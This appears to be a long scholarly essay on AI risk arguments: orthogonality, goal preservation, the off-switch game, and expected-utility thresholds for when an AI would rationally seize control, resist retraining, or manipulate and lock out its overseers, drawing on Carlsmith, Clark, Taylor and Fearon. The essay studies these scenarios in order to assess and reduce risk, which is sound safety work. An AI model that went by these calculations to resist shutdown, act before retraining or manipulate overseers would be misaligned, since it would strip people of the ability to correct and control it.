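The alternative is to make both premises about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon doubt that such intelligence would be enough for an AI to escape human control. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's chess computer is dangerous because it has begun to take into account electricity supplies and its opponents' psychology. Müller and Cannon call this widening the *frame*, the range of things that a system treats as relevant to its problem.

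Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A system that could take over the world would have to think like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can look far enough beyond its task to notice that it needs to stay switched on would not also notice that it could question its goal.

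Their own example suggests an answer. The general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, and every change of frame in the story serves that aim. She might ask whether her side deserves to win, but she could be an excellent general without doing so.

### Having a thought and acting on it

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program to show how arbitrary the line looks. The program can supposedly realise that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly can't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

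Häggström replies that "accessible" could mean two things. A thought is *weakly accessible* to a system if the system can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the system can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether some things matter more than Go. But greater intelligence can make a thought less strongly accessible, because intelligent agents are better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false if "better" means "better for winning at Go".

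That reading of "better" is contentious, but Häggström's point still holds if we replace it with another. Suppose the program works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. It can accept either conclusion as fact and still have no reason to change its plans, because its goal doesn't involve commandments or pleasure.

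In an online discussion of their paper with readers, Müller and Cannon said they interpret the orthogonality thesis as implying that an agent *cannot consider* whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. A reader answered that agents can consider anything without being moved by it. The reader was right about the thesis, which places no limits on what an agent can think about.

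Another reader suggested a way to imagine the Go program's position. Suppose you are convinced that you are in a simulation, that the people around you are unconscious characters, and that everyone you love will be tortured for ever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would understand the suggestion that some things matter more than this game, but you would reject it, and you would consider bribery to make white win. A program that cared only about Go wouldn't need any strange beliefs to behave like this. It could answer questions about suffering correctly and still carry on playing.

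In the same discussion, Müller and Cannon admitted that they had no theory of goals, and left open whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything. Häggström's reply depends on the answer. He imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and while it is deciding, its only goal is to make paperclips. It therefore compares the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will usually keep the one it has.

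Häggström goes through the four possibilities on this basis. A superintelligence would be able to reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it wouldn't be a superintelligence. It would probably do so sometimes, though how often may depend on its design. It would act on whatever goal it ended up with, because in AI theory a system's goal is just what it acts to achieve. But he doubts that reflection would lead it to revise the goal, except in special cases.

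In one special case, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it along with every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser agrees and rewrites its goal because that is the way to get the most paperclips, without ever coming to think that ecosystems are more important.

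Human arguments for being nice will likewise persuade a paperclip maximiser only if niceness leads to more paperclips than anything else it could do. We could offer to make paperclips in exchange for our lives, or point out that our varied experience might give us useful ideas. Either argument could show that sparing us would lead to *some* paperclips, but the system will compare this with the alternatives, such as using our atoms to build specialised machines, or scanning our brains and simulating a greater variety of lives than we would ever have lived.

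Humans seem much more flexible than this. Häggström suggests that our flexibility may come from confusion about what we want, and that we try out different aims until one suits us. If so, a person who gives up counting sand has discovered that counting sand was never their final goal. This would explain many apparent changes of goal, but it's difficult to test, because we can attribute almost any change to a deeper goal that was there all along.

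The biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a version of this problem to Häggström, asking why a supremely intelligent maximiser couldn't move beyond its concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute.

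### Reasons that bind every rational agent

The disagreement is now about whether "worthier" can mean anything beyond "better by the agent's own goals", which philosophers have long disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts *desire-based theories*, on which a madman ought to intend whatever would serve his mad desires, with *value-based theories*, on which this presumably isn't true. On a value-based theory, a paperclip maximiser that destroyed the world would be ignoring reasons that apply to it whether or not it cares about them.

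The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that reason is the slave of the passions and can't produce a passion by itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) applies this to AI and concludes that good goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. The usual opposing view is Immanuel Kant's, which Müller and Cannon summarise as holding that more rational agents see more clearly what is moral and are more strongly motivated to do it.

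Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom saying that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume's theory but doesn't presuppose it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* explains why it might not need to. The thesis resembles Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but it replaces "reason" with mere efficiency at solving problems. Someone could agree with Kant that a fully rational being would never exterminate humanity and still believe that a very efficient problem-solver might.

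Häggström sets out what would have to be true for intelligence alone to make a system good:

- *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in the sense he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- *Moral internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three claims are controversial among philosophers. The first two aren't enough without the third, because a system could know that extermination is wrong and not care.

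Müller and Cannon consider whether defenders of the standard argument could rely on such a system, which has moral insight but no moral motivation. They ask whether moral insight is possible without motivation, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. The second question is irrelevant, because a paperclip maximiser has plenty of motivation and lacks only the moral kind.

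The first question is harder. A defender of Müller and Cannon could argue that a mind that fully understood what agony is like would see a reason to prevent it. Many people find this convincing when they think about their own pain. But a skilled torturer is skilled partly because he understands other people's pain very well. A Kantian can answer that the torturer's understanding is defective in some way, which may be true, but the defect doesn't stop him from planning.

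If general intelligence includes being moved by moral reasons, then a paperclip maximiser doesn't have it, and Müller and Cannon are right that the standard argument uses two notions of intelligence. But the argument can be restated without the word "intelligence". Taking control would require predicting people, persuading them, designing technology and revising plans when they fail. A system has to understand ethics to predict people who care about it, but none of these tasks obviously requires the system itself to care. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon maintained that instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that the generality needed for an existential risk would rule out orthogonality. Their paper supports the first claim with Go programs, but offers little support for the second beyond the question of where to draw the line.

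They also suggest that defenders of the standard argument might have to be relativists, who hold that any goal is as good as any other. A relativist who warned of human extinction could mean only that it would be bad by their own ethics, and there would be no way to discuss who was right. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of moral realism, yet says he discusses ethics almost every day. A moral realist can also accept the orthogonality thesis, by rejecting internalism.

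Even if Häggström's tall order were true, people might not be safe. Müller and Cannon told readers they assumed that reflecting on goals wouldn't give random results. One reader replied that this isn't enough, because AI systems might reliably conclude that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. Häggström mentions a possibility from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If the true morality requires maximising pleasure, a system that followed it would convert all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't hold that view.

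A system might also question its goal too late. Another reader imagined one that turned galaxies into supercomputers, proved every possible theorem about Go and, some 30 million years later, decided that Go didn't matter. Müller and Cannon's argument works only if the system questions its goal before it acts, and a system able to do this might still do it too late.

Häggström concludes that all three claims might be true, and that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose someone gives moral realism a 60 per cent chance, and each of the other two claims a 60 per cent chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then about 22 per cent. Even if their all being true would make us completely safe, a risk that would otherwise be 10 per cent falls only to about 8 per cent.

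Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating a system's changing goals as a path through a space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the path can end almost anywhere, and if the tall order holds, it can end at only one point. There might also be a moderate number of possible endpoints. Reflection would then rule out some bizarre goals but leave several stable ones, and designers would have to make sure that a system started close enough to a good one. Müller and Cannon's observations about people fit this possibility at least as well as they fit the idea that everyone who thinks hard enough reaches the same goal.

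### Would it be irrational to give up a goal?

Häggström's maximiser keeps its goal for the standard reason that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Southan and his co-authors distinguish *means-rationality*, their term for instrumental rationality, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to have both. Southan and his co-authors leave ends-rationality aside because the instrumental convergence thesis is only about means. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it still has.

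In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and spends the next day doing something else. She was working towards her goal on the first day, and she no longer had it when she left the wall half painted on the second. The timing problem is that there seems to be no time at which she neglected a goal that she had.

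In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it can be instrumentally rational. He argues only that giving the goal up isn't instrumentally *irrational*, and says that the argument doesn't predict what any agent will do.

Several people in the discussion raised the obvious objection that Marian acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she presses. Southan et al. call this the "delay objection". They agree that it would normally be irrational to make sure now that you will lack something you need later. But they make an exception when the thing you will lack is the goal itself, because by the time you fail to achieve it, it is no longer your goal.

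The critic replies that means-rationality depends on whether an agent takes the necessary means to her goal while she has it, not on whether she ends up failing. Someone who takes every sensible step is still rational if bad luck defeats them, and good luck doesn't make it rational to ignore a necessary step. Pressing the button was a necessary means to Marian's goal while she had it. This reply seems right. If she had thrown away her paint on the first evening, we would have called it a mistake then, without waiting until the second day.

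Expected utility theory makes the objection more precise. Suppose the furniture workshop system will make 100 chairs this year, and next year it will make 100 of whatever it then wants. Tonight it can keep wanting chairs or switch to wanting tables. If its utility is the total number of chairs, keeping the goal is worth 200 and switching is worth 100. The system compares these options using the goal it has tonight, so the value it would place on tables next year doesn't count.

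The result changes if the system scores each year by the goal it has in that year. It then gets 100 for this year's chairs and 100 for next year's tables, and has no reason to prefer either option. But it would have a reason to give itself a very easy goal, such as having a roof on the workshop, and collect an enormous score for doing nothing. One participant in the discussion said he knew of no way to formalise goals that a system wouldn't protect without creating this problem.

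Southan denies that his argument relies on either way of scoring. He says that an agent could evaluate the future by its present goal, notice that it won't have the goal by then, and regard the later failure as irrelevant. Another participant thought this described a goal without a desire. If I tell my boss that my goal is to finish a report, but I don't care whether it gets finished, it's hard to see how finishing it is my goal. Southan uses a less demanding definition, in which a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about. He thinks that a superintelligence might have goals without having anything like human desires or well-being.

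The timing problem therefore barely applies to a system that maximises the total number of paperclips, because its present goal already covers the future. It may apply to agents whose goals are more like intentions, which people often drop without being irrational. The definition of rationality doesn't determine which kind of goal an AI system will have. One participant argued that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, because humans are roughly like that and no one has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a claim about the systems people are likely to build, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover any likely superintelligence.

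Even if Southan and his co-authors are right, the practical benefit is limited. A system could either let its designers change its goal or stop them from doing so, and neither would be irrational. A system that doesn't protect its goals could also easily drift from a harmless goal to a dangerous one.

### Uncertainty and the off switch

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors suggests that a system whose goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier would be open to correction. Perhaps designers should therefore deliberately make systems unsure what their goal should be. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell examined this idea with a simple mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

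A robot is considering an action. Its goal is whatever its human wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, and the human knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
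- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the human will allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad.

The robot therefore does best by letting the human control the switch. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If *U* is the unknown value of the action, the robot gets the larger of E[*U*] and 0 by deciding for itself, and E[max(*U*, 0)] by waiting for a human who always decides correctly. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, since choosing after you learn the answer can't be worse on average than choosing before. A robot like this would be foolish to disable its off switch, because it would lose information about its own goal.

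The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the outcome will be good. If it gives the good outcome probability *p*, waiting beats acting by 6(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 1. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is better only when *e* is below 6(1 − *p*)/(6 + 4*p*).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who is always right | Highest human error rate at which waiting is still better |
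|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 6.25% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure should ignore a human who is wrong even one time in a hundred. This would be reasonable if its confidence were justified, but a robot can be confident and mistaken. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that programmers' errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. The system obeys because it treats the command as information about what is valuable. If its designers have misinformed it about what might be valuable, or about how much the human knows, it may conclude that the command contains no useful information.

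Suppose the action is really worth −6, but a programming error has made the robot 99 per cent sure that it is worth +10. The robot also believes, correctly, that its human makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.84 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts without giving the human a chance to switch it off, and the result is −6. If it had waited, the human would have stopped it 19 times out of 20.

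Learning makes this worse. A robot that starts out very uncertain and watches people for years will become more confident and move down the table. People lose little when it stops listening if it has learned the right lesson, but if it has learned the wrong one, they can no longer correct it by objecting. Designers could try to keep the robot permanently uncertain, but a robot that never became confident about anything would keep interrupting people to ask.

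The game also assumes a robot that already wants what the human wants. Other kinds of uncertainty wouldn't have the same effect. A paperclip maximiser might be very unsure how many paperclips a plan would produce, but it would gain nothing by letting people veto the plan, because they would veto it for killing them, not for producing too few paperclips. So the off-switch game describes a system whose designers have managed to make it pursue human wishes without specifying them all in advance. It doesn't show whether a system with the wrong goal would come to doubt that goal.

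A system might also accept shutdown because deferring to people is one of its final goals, however confident it is about everything else. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. A robot that valued deference for its own sake would wait for permission even if it was 99 per cent sure of its plan, as long as it valued deference at more than the roughly 0.4 points it expected to lose by waiting. Large enough stakes would outweigh this fixed preference, as they would the workshop system's scruple.

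## When an attempt to take control serves the system's own goals

A paperclip maximiser that never doubts its goal may still have good reason to leave people alone, because if it tried to take control and failed, it could lose all the paperclips it would otherwise have made. This is the second sense of "unwise" in the dilemma, meaning imprudent by the system's own goals. Whether a bid for control is imprudent depends on a calculation like the one in the workshop system's choice between 100 chairs and a gamble on 300.

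Let a successful bid be worth 1 to the system, a failed bid *f* and restraint *c*, where restraint means the best thing the system could do instead. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected utility of bidding is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is greater than *c* when

*p* > (*c* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

For the workshop system, 300 chairs count as 1, so *c* is 1/3, *f* is 0 and the threshold is one in three, as before. If failure were as bad for the system as success is good, *f* would be −1 and the threshold would rise to two in three. If failure left the system no worse off than restraint, the threshold would be zero, and any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile for the system.

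### How soon the goal is satisfied

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system gets 1 unit of resources if it doesn't try to take control, a million if it tries and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, as a paperclip maximiser's roughly is, not trying is worth a millionth as much as success. The system should therefore try whenever its chance of success is better than one in a million.

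Now suppose the system's utility is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the number of units it has. This rises quickly at first and then flattens out. One unit is worth 0.5, nine units are worth 0.9, and a million units are worth 0.999999. If success brings a million units and failure brings none, the system should try to take control only if its chance of success is above about one half when restraint would bring it 1 unit, or above about nine-tenths when restraint would bring it 9.

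| Units that restraint brings | Threshold if utility is proportional to resources | Threshold if utility is *x*/(*x* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 9 | 9 in a million | 90% |
| 99 | 99 in a million | 99% |

Both systems always prefer more resources to fewer. But the second can get most of what it wants without a fight, so it would be foolish to risk that for the small remainder.

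An upper limit on utility makes a system this cautious only if restraint would achieve much of the possible utility. If the formula were *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000), utility could still never exceed 1, but one unit would be worth only about a millionth, and a million units would be worth a half. The threshold would then be about two in a million.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that the best harmless alternative would be worth almost nothing to such an AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. That would put the AI in the top row of the table, where even the quickly satisfied system should try to take control at odds of 1 in 50. People could try to make restraint worth more to the AI by promising it a share of future resources, but the commenter doubted that they could bind themselves to keep that promise.

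The guess is reasonable for a system that wants something people don't want to supply, such as a planet covered in paperclips. It is less convincing for a system whose goal is a slightly distorted version of what its developers intended. Thorstad's example, a system that cares too much about green tea, would already get most of what it wants in a world run by people.

### Waiting, risk and forbidden means

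A system that doesn't bid for control now can still do so later. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and never bidding is worth 0.3. If a bid now has a 60 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.6, which is much better than never bidding. But suppose the chance will be 90 per cent next year, and the system is 80 per cent sure that it will still be running with the same goal. Waiting is then worth at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the system should wait.

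So a system can have a low threshold without being reckless. A paperclip maximiser might try to take control at odds of one in a million if that were its only chance, but turn down odds of one in two if it expected better ones soon.

The threat of retraining or replacement makes waiting less attractive. If the system has only an even chance of keeping its goal until next year, waiting to bid for control is worth 0.45, so it should bid now. In this example, it should wait only if its chance of keeping its goal that long is above two in three.

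The same threat makes permanent restraint less valuable. The quickly satisfied system with 9 units had a threshold of about 90 per cent. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that its developers will give it a different goal before it can use those units, and that its present goal would then get nothing. Restraint is now worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the threshold falls to about 54 per cent. Developers who plan to retrain a system to make it safer could therefore give it a reason to act sooner, if it knows about the plan and can do something about it.

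The quickly satisfied system is averse to risk in one sense, since it prefers 9 units for certain to an 80 per cent chance of a million. A system could also be averse to risk in a way that expected utility theory doesn't allow, by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability. If it squared its chance of success before doing the calculation, a threshold of one half would rise to about 71 per cent. A threshold of one in a million would rise only to one in a thousand, so the system could still try to take control when it would almost certainly fail.

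Aversion to risk does not always favour restraint either. If people might switch a system off at any moment, remaining under their control is risky too. A cautious system with a very safe way of taking control might use it to avoid being switched off.

A large enough prize could outweigh the workshop system's scruple about stealing. But if the system's goal is quickly satisfied, it soon has little left to gain. With 9 units, it already has a utility of 0.9, and its utility can't exceed 1. If the scruple counts any attempt as a loss of more than 0.1, the system will therefore not make one, however large the prize. A scruple of fixed weight is much safer in a system whose other goals can be nearly satisfied than in one that always has a use for more.

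### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, has names for most of these quantities. He compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that doesn't involve seizing power, and considers four of its attitudes:

- *satisfaction*, how good the peaceful plan is by the AI's lights;
- *ambition*, how much it values the power it would gain;
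- *inhibition*, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power;
- *failure aversion*, how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

He applies them to the employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then move abroad under a false identity. Her ambition is therefore how much she wants $10 million *as a fugitive*, which may be much less than she would want it in her present life. An AI could face the same problem if a takeover would wreck the factories and power stations it would otherwise use. If it needed help from other AIs, it might also have to share what was left.

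Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI's agency has to meet before it could choose to take control. It has to be able to make and compare plans, act on that planning, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to consider taking control in the first place. A language model may be able to write a good business plan without choosing its own words by planning their effects.

The system must also care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to get power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit from stealing extra computing power, but it wouldn't have time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, but people will want help with goals such as growing a company over five years. He also thinks a system could come to care about the more distant future by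 accident, for example if it understood "harmlessness" to include preventing harm far in the future.

Carlsmith expects that building AI that can do long and complicated jobs will by default produce systems that meet these conditions or come close. He is much less sure that seizing power would then be rational, even for a superintelligent AI. He thinks writers on AI risk, including himself in his 2021 report, have often passed over this step too quickly.

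The answer depends partly on whether the power-seeking is what he calls *easy* or *non-easy*. Power-seeking is easy if an attempt would be very likely to succeed, and non-easy if an attempt has a real chance of succeeding but could well fail. For example, someone might get away with robbing the local chemist's, but if success is far from certain, the risk of arrest matters a great deal.

In an easy case, *p* is close to 1 and the possible losses from failure hardly affect the decision. A system with no scruples should then try to take control if it prefers the result of success to the result of restraint. Even the quickly satisfied system with 99 units should try if it is 99.9 per cent sure of winning a million. The classic argument therefore requires only a weak form of instrumental convergence, because it concerns a superintelligence so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over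 with almost no risk or sacrifice. Almost any use for more resources would then be reason enough to try.

Scruples may also matter less to such a system, because it can probably find a route they don't cover, as in Arbital's warning about prohibitions. Carlsmith points out that this depends on the number of routes rather than how likely each is to succeed, though he expects the two to go together. He also doubts that loopholes would be as hard to close as people often assume. If developers could reliably instil aversions to lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else people would object to at the time, few routes might be left. But developers would need much better control over what a system learns to dislike than anyone has demonstrated.

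Except in easy cases, small changes to any of the four attitudes or to the odds can reverse the decision. Carlsmith divides the remedies into *motivation control*, which shapes what an AI wants, and *option control*, which shapes what it can do. He thinks researchers have focused too much on extremes, such as an AI that would be safe with unlimited power, or security that would hold against an AI with the worst possible motives. Societies prevent most theft by combining locks with moral education, and neither has to be perfect.

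The threshold shows why a mixture of measures can work. Suppose a system values restraint at 0.5 and failure at 0, and has a 60 per cent chance of success. Better security that cut the chance to 45 per cent would make an attempt to take control irrational, and so would better treatment that raised the value of restraint to 0.65. Making failure worse for the system would also work, but Carlsmith warns people to be very careful with that option, for ethical and practical reasons.

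Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would face an easy case if progress were very fast. But its developers would probably already have slightly weaker AIs working on security and watching it, so it wouldn't arrive in a world like today's. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if those weaker AIs can be trusted.

### The power to intervene as a cost

People may shut a system down or retrain it even if it never tries to take control. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats this possibility as a drawback for almost any goal. Suppose a system would achieve *X* if nobody intervened, people intervene with probability *v*, and an intervention reduces what the system achieves by *L* on average. The system can then expect to achieve *X* − *vL*. Other things being equal, it can expect to achieve more if people become less likely to intervene, whether its goal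 is to make chairs or calculate digits of pi.

Clark considers four ways the system could respond: complying, making itself indispensable, influencing the people who could overrule it, or removing them. His argument doesn't establish which it will choose, because that depends on how much each one would set back its goals and how likely each is to work. If every way of reducing the risk would harm its goals more than help them, the system has no incentive to try any of them, even though it would prefer a lower risk.

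The furniture workshop example illustrates how strong the incentive might be. Suppose the system would make 100 chairs if left alone, but there is a one in ten chance that the owners will interrupt it and it will make only 50. On average, it would make 95. Locking the owners out would let it make all 100, but if the attempt failed, they would switch it off and it would make none. The attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 95 per cent likely to work.

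Suppose the system could instead try to persuade the owners never to interrupt it. If it failed, they would watch it slightly more closely, and it could expect to make 94 chairs. It has one chair to lose and five to gain, so it should try if its chance of success is above one in six. When people rarely intervene, their power to do so may give a system good reason to try persuading them, even though it gives the system little reason to revolt openly. Clark notes that the incentive to persuade also weakens as intervention becomes less likely, because the system has less to gain.

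He argues that a system whose goal really requires human beings to flourish can't achieve it by killing everyone, but could still gain by manipulating the few people who can overrule it, provided that everyone else's welfare improved as a result. This is possible because the goal may not require people to remain in charge.

Suppose 100 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion, and its goal is to maximise everyone's total welfare. Even if manipulating the overseers destroyed all the value in their lives, the total would fall by only one part in 80 million. Ignoring the resources the attempt would use and the chance that it fails, manipulation serves the system's goal if everyone else gains more than the overseers lose. The system's concern for people would then lead it to take authority that nobody had given it.

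Clark accepts that some welfare goals would prevent this. One forbids the system from ever violating people's autonomy, instead of treating autonomy as a quantity to add up. Another counts unaccountable rule as a loss to everyone who lives under it, so the harm grows with the population. Designers who want a benevolent system to leave people in charge would have to make that part of its goal.

The argument is sound within its limits, but its conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. Clark himself says that the basic claim is nearly true by definition once they are met. The most important condition is that the system sees no benefit in being corrected. The off-switch game showed one way this condition can fail, since a robot that is unsure of its goal can learn something when a human stops it. A system that is certain of its goal may also want supervision, because it may expect to make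 mistakes.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that the workshop's saw will slip out of line and ruin 40 chairs, and that the owners would always notice in time. The system expects to make 95 chairs with the owners present and 92 without them. It would therefore do worse by locking them out, even if the attempt were certain to work and the system had no doubt that its goal was to make chairs. Clark allows for this case, and it may describe many systems that are not yet much better at their work than the people who check it. This incentive to keep human oversight offers less protection as systems improve, because a system that rarely made mistakes would gain little from having people catch them.

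Clark also assumes that the system can rank any two outcomes and maximises expected utility. He admits that this excludes the agents in Thornley's proposal, which would make a system safe to shut down by deliberately leaving gaps in its preferences. Designers might therefore be able to remove the incentive Clark identifies, and he says it is an open question how many real systems would have it.

### Able to act but unable to judge

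Like *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, all these calculations assume that the system has a fairly good idea of its chances of success. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, drops that assumption and argues that AI systems may become able to carry out dangerous parts of a takeover before they can tell whether the whole plan makes sense.

Carlsmith begins with the motive. Training might lead a model to seek power for its own sake. This could happen, for example, if gaining power often helps the model succeed in training. Reinforcement might then make the model value power in itself rather than only as a means, much as some people come to love money.

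Taylor also refers to *persona selection*, an idea that *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out in detail. On their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from the text it is trained on. Later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Fiction contains plenty of machines that seize power, so a model might end up with some of their traits. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training material.

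Taylor also argues that AI systems have very uneven abilities. They do well at self-contained tasks with easily verified results, such as hacking, his main example. They are much worse at judging how far a particular action would advance a larger plan. Training by trial and error would plausibly produce this unevenness. A program can check whether a break-in worked thousands of times over, but nobody can run thousands of takeovers to teach a system when attempting one is a good idea.

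Taylor gives three scenarios in which models carry out dangerous actions as part of a plan that has no plausible chance of winning them power. The plan's failure doesn't undo the damage. Suppose a plan begins with breaking into a hospital's computers and then a power company's, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and ends with a step that works one time in a hundred. The whole plan succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, but both break-ins succeed 81 per cent of the time.

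A system could make such an attempt for two different reasons. It might miscalculate, believing that a hopeless plan has an even chance of success, or it might not calculate at all because it is acting out a character or following a habit. The dilemma fails in the first case because a system that can act well may still judge badly. It fails in the second because even a system that could see the attempt was unwise might make it anyway.

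Neither case gives much support to instrumental convergence. Carlsmith points out that if we stop assuming that seizing power makes sense for an AI, it becomes much less clear why many different AIs would try it. If a system values power for its own sake, the prediction that it will seek power rests on a theory about which values training produces, and that theory needs its own evidence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that later GPT models are plainly more intelligent than earlier ones, and that the trend will continue past the human level. Both claims can be true, because every ability might improve while some stay far ahead of others. Taylor's argument requires this gap to last only for a while, since he expects a period of danger that begins before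 AIs are capable of a well-judged attempt to take control.

The gap might be too small to matter. A serious break-in requires some judgement, because the attacker has to choose targets, predict how the defenders will react and decide when to give up. A system that does this well may also recognise when a plan to take control is hopeless. A system that is bad at long plans may lose track of this plan too, and so fail to meet Carlsmith's condition that an AI has to stick to its plan.

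Bad judgement could also make a system too timid. Carlsmith imagines a man without a conscience who would gladly rob his elderly neighbour but never thinks of it, and an AI might likewise overlook an attempt to take control that would have served its goals. But missed attempts don't cancel out mistaken ones when there are many opportunities. If a system wrongly decides to try to take control on only 1 per cent of occasions, and these errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 100 occasions.

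Researchers could test Taylor's view by asking models to predict whether long plans will work, and comparing the accuracy of those predictions with the models' skill at the separate steps. It would count against him if the models that were best at hacking also made good predictions and abandoned plans they expected to fail, or if models sought power only where it helped with a task. A real break-in is not enough to confirm his view, because the agents may have had a different goal. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that the attack on the AI company Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but that the agents lacked the ambition to take over.

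If Taylor is right, some of the remedies for rational power-seeking won't work. Cutting a plan's chance of success from 60 to 45 per cent can deter a system that weighs its options, but it makes no difference to one that ignores the odds or badly misjudges them. Taylor therefore recommends putting more effort into option control. Option control helps only if it stops the separate steps, including the break-in at the hospital, as well as the takeover they were meant to lead to.

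## Humans, rival systems and successors as reasons for restraint

The threshold for a rational bid for control was based on a fixed value for restraint, but the people who would lose from such a bid can change that value. They can offer the system a better deal or switch it off before it acts, and a competent system has to allow for both. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem among states, which also have conflicting goals, can take things from each other by force, and have no higher authority to settle their disputes.

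### War as failed bargaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observes that war is costly whoever wins, so both sides would be better off if they could reach the same settlement without fighting. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they couldn't find a deal that both preferred, as well as why each expected to gain from fighting.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system and humanity dividing a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Let *p* be the system's chance of winning, *a* the damage the conflict does to the system and *h* the damage it does to humans. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to the system and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. The system should accept any share above *p* − *a*, and humans should let it have any share below *p* + *h*. As long as fighting does some damage, some deals satisfy both.

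If the system would win with probability 0.7 and conflict reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, fighting is worth 0.6 to the system and 0.2 to humans. Both sides would therefore do better with any division that gives the system between 0.6 and 0.8 than by fighting.

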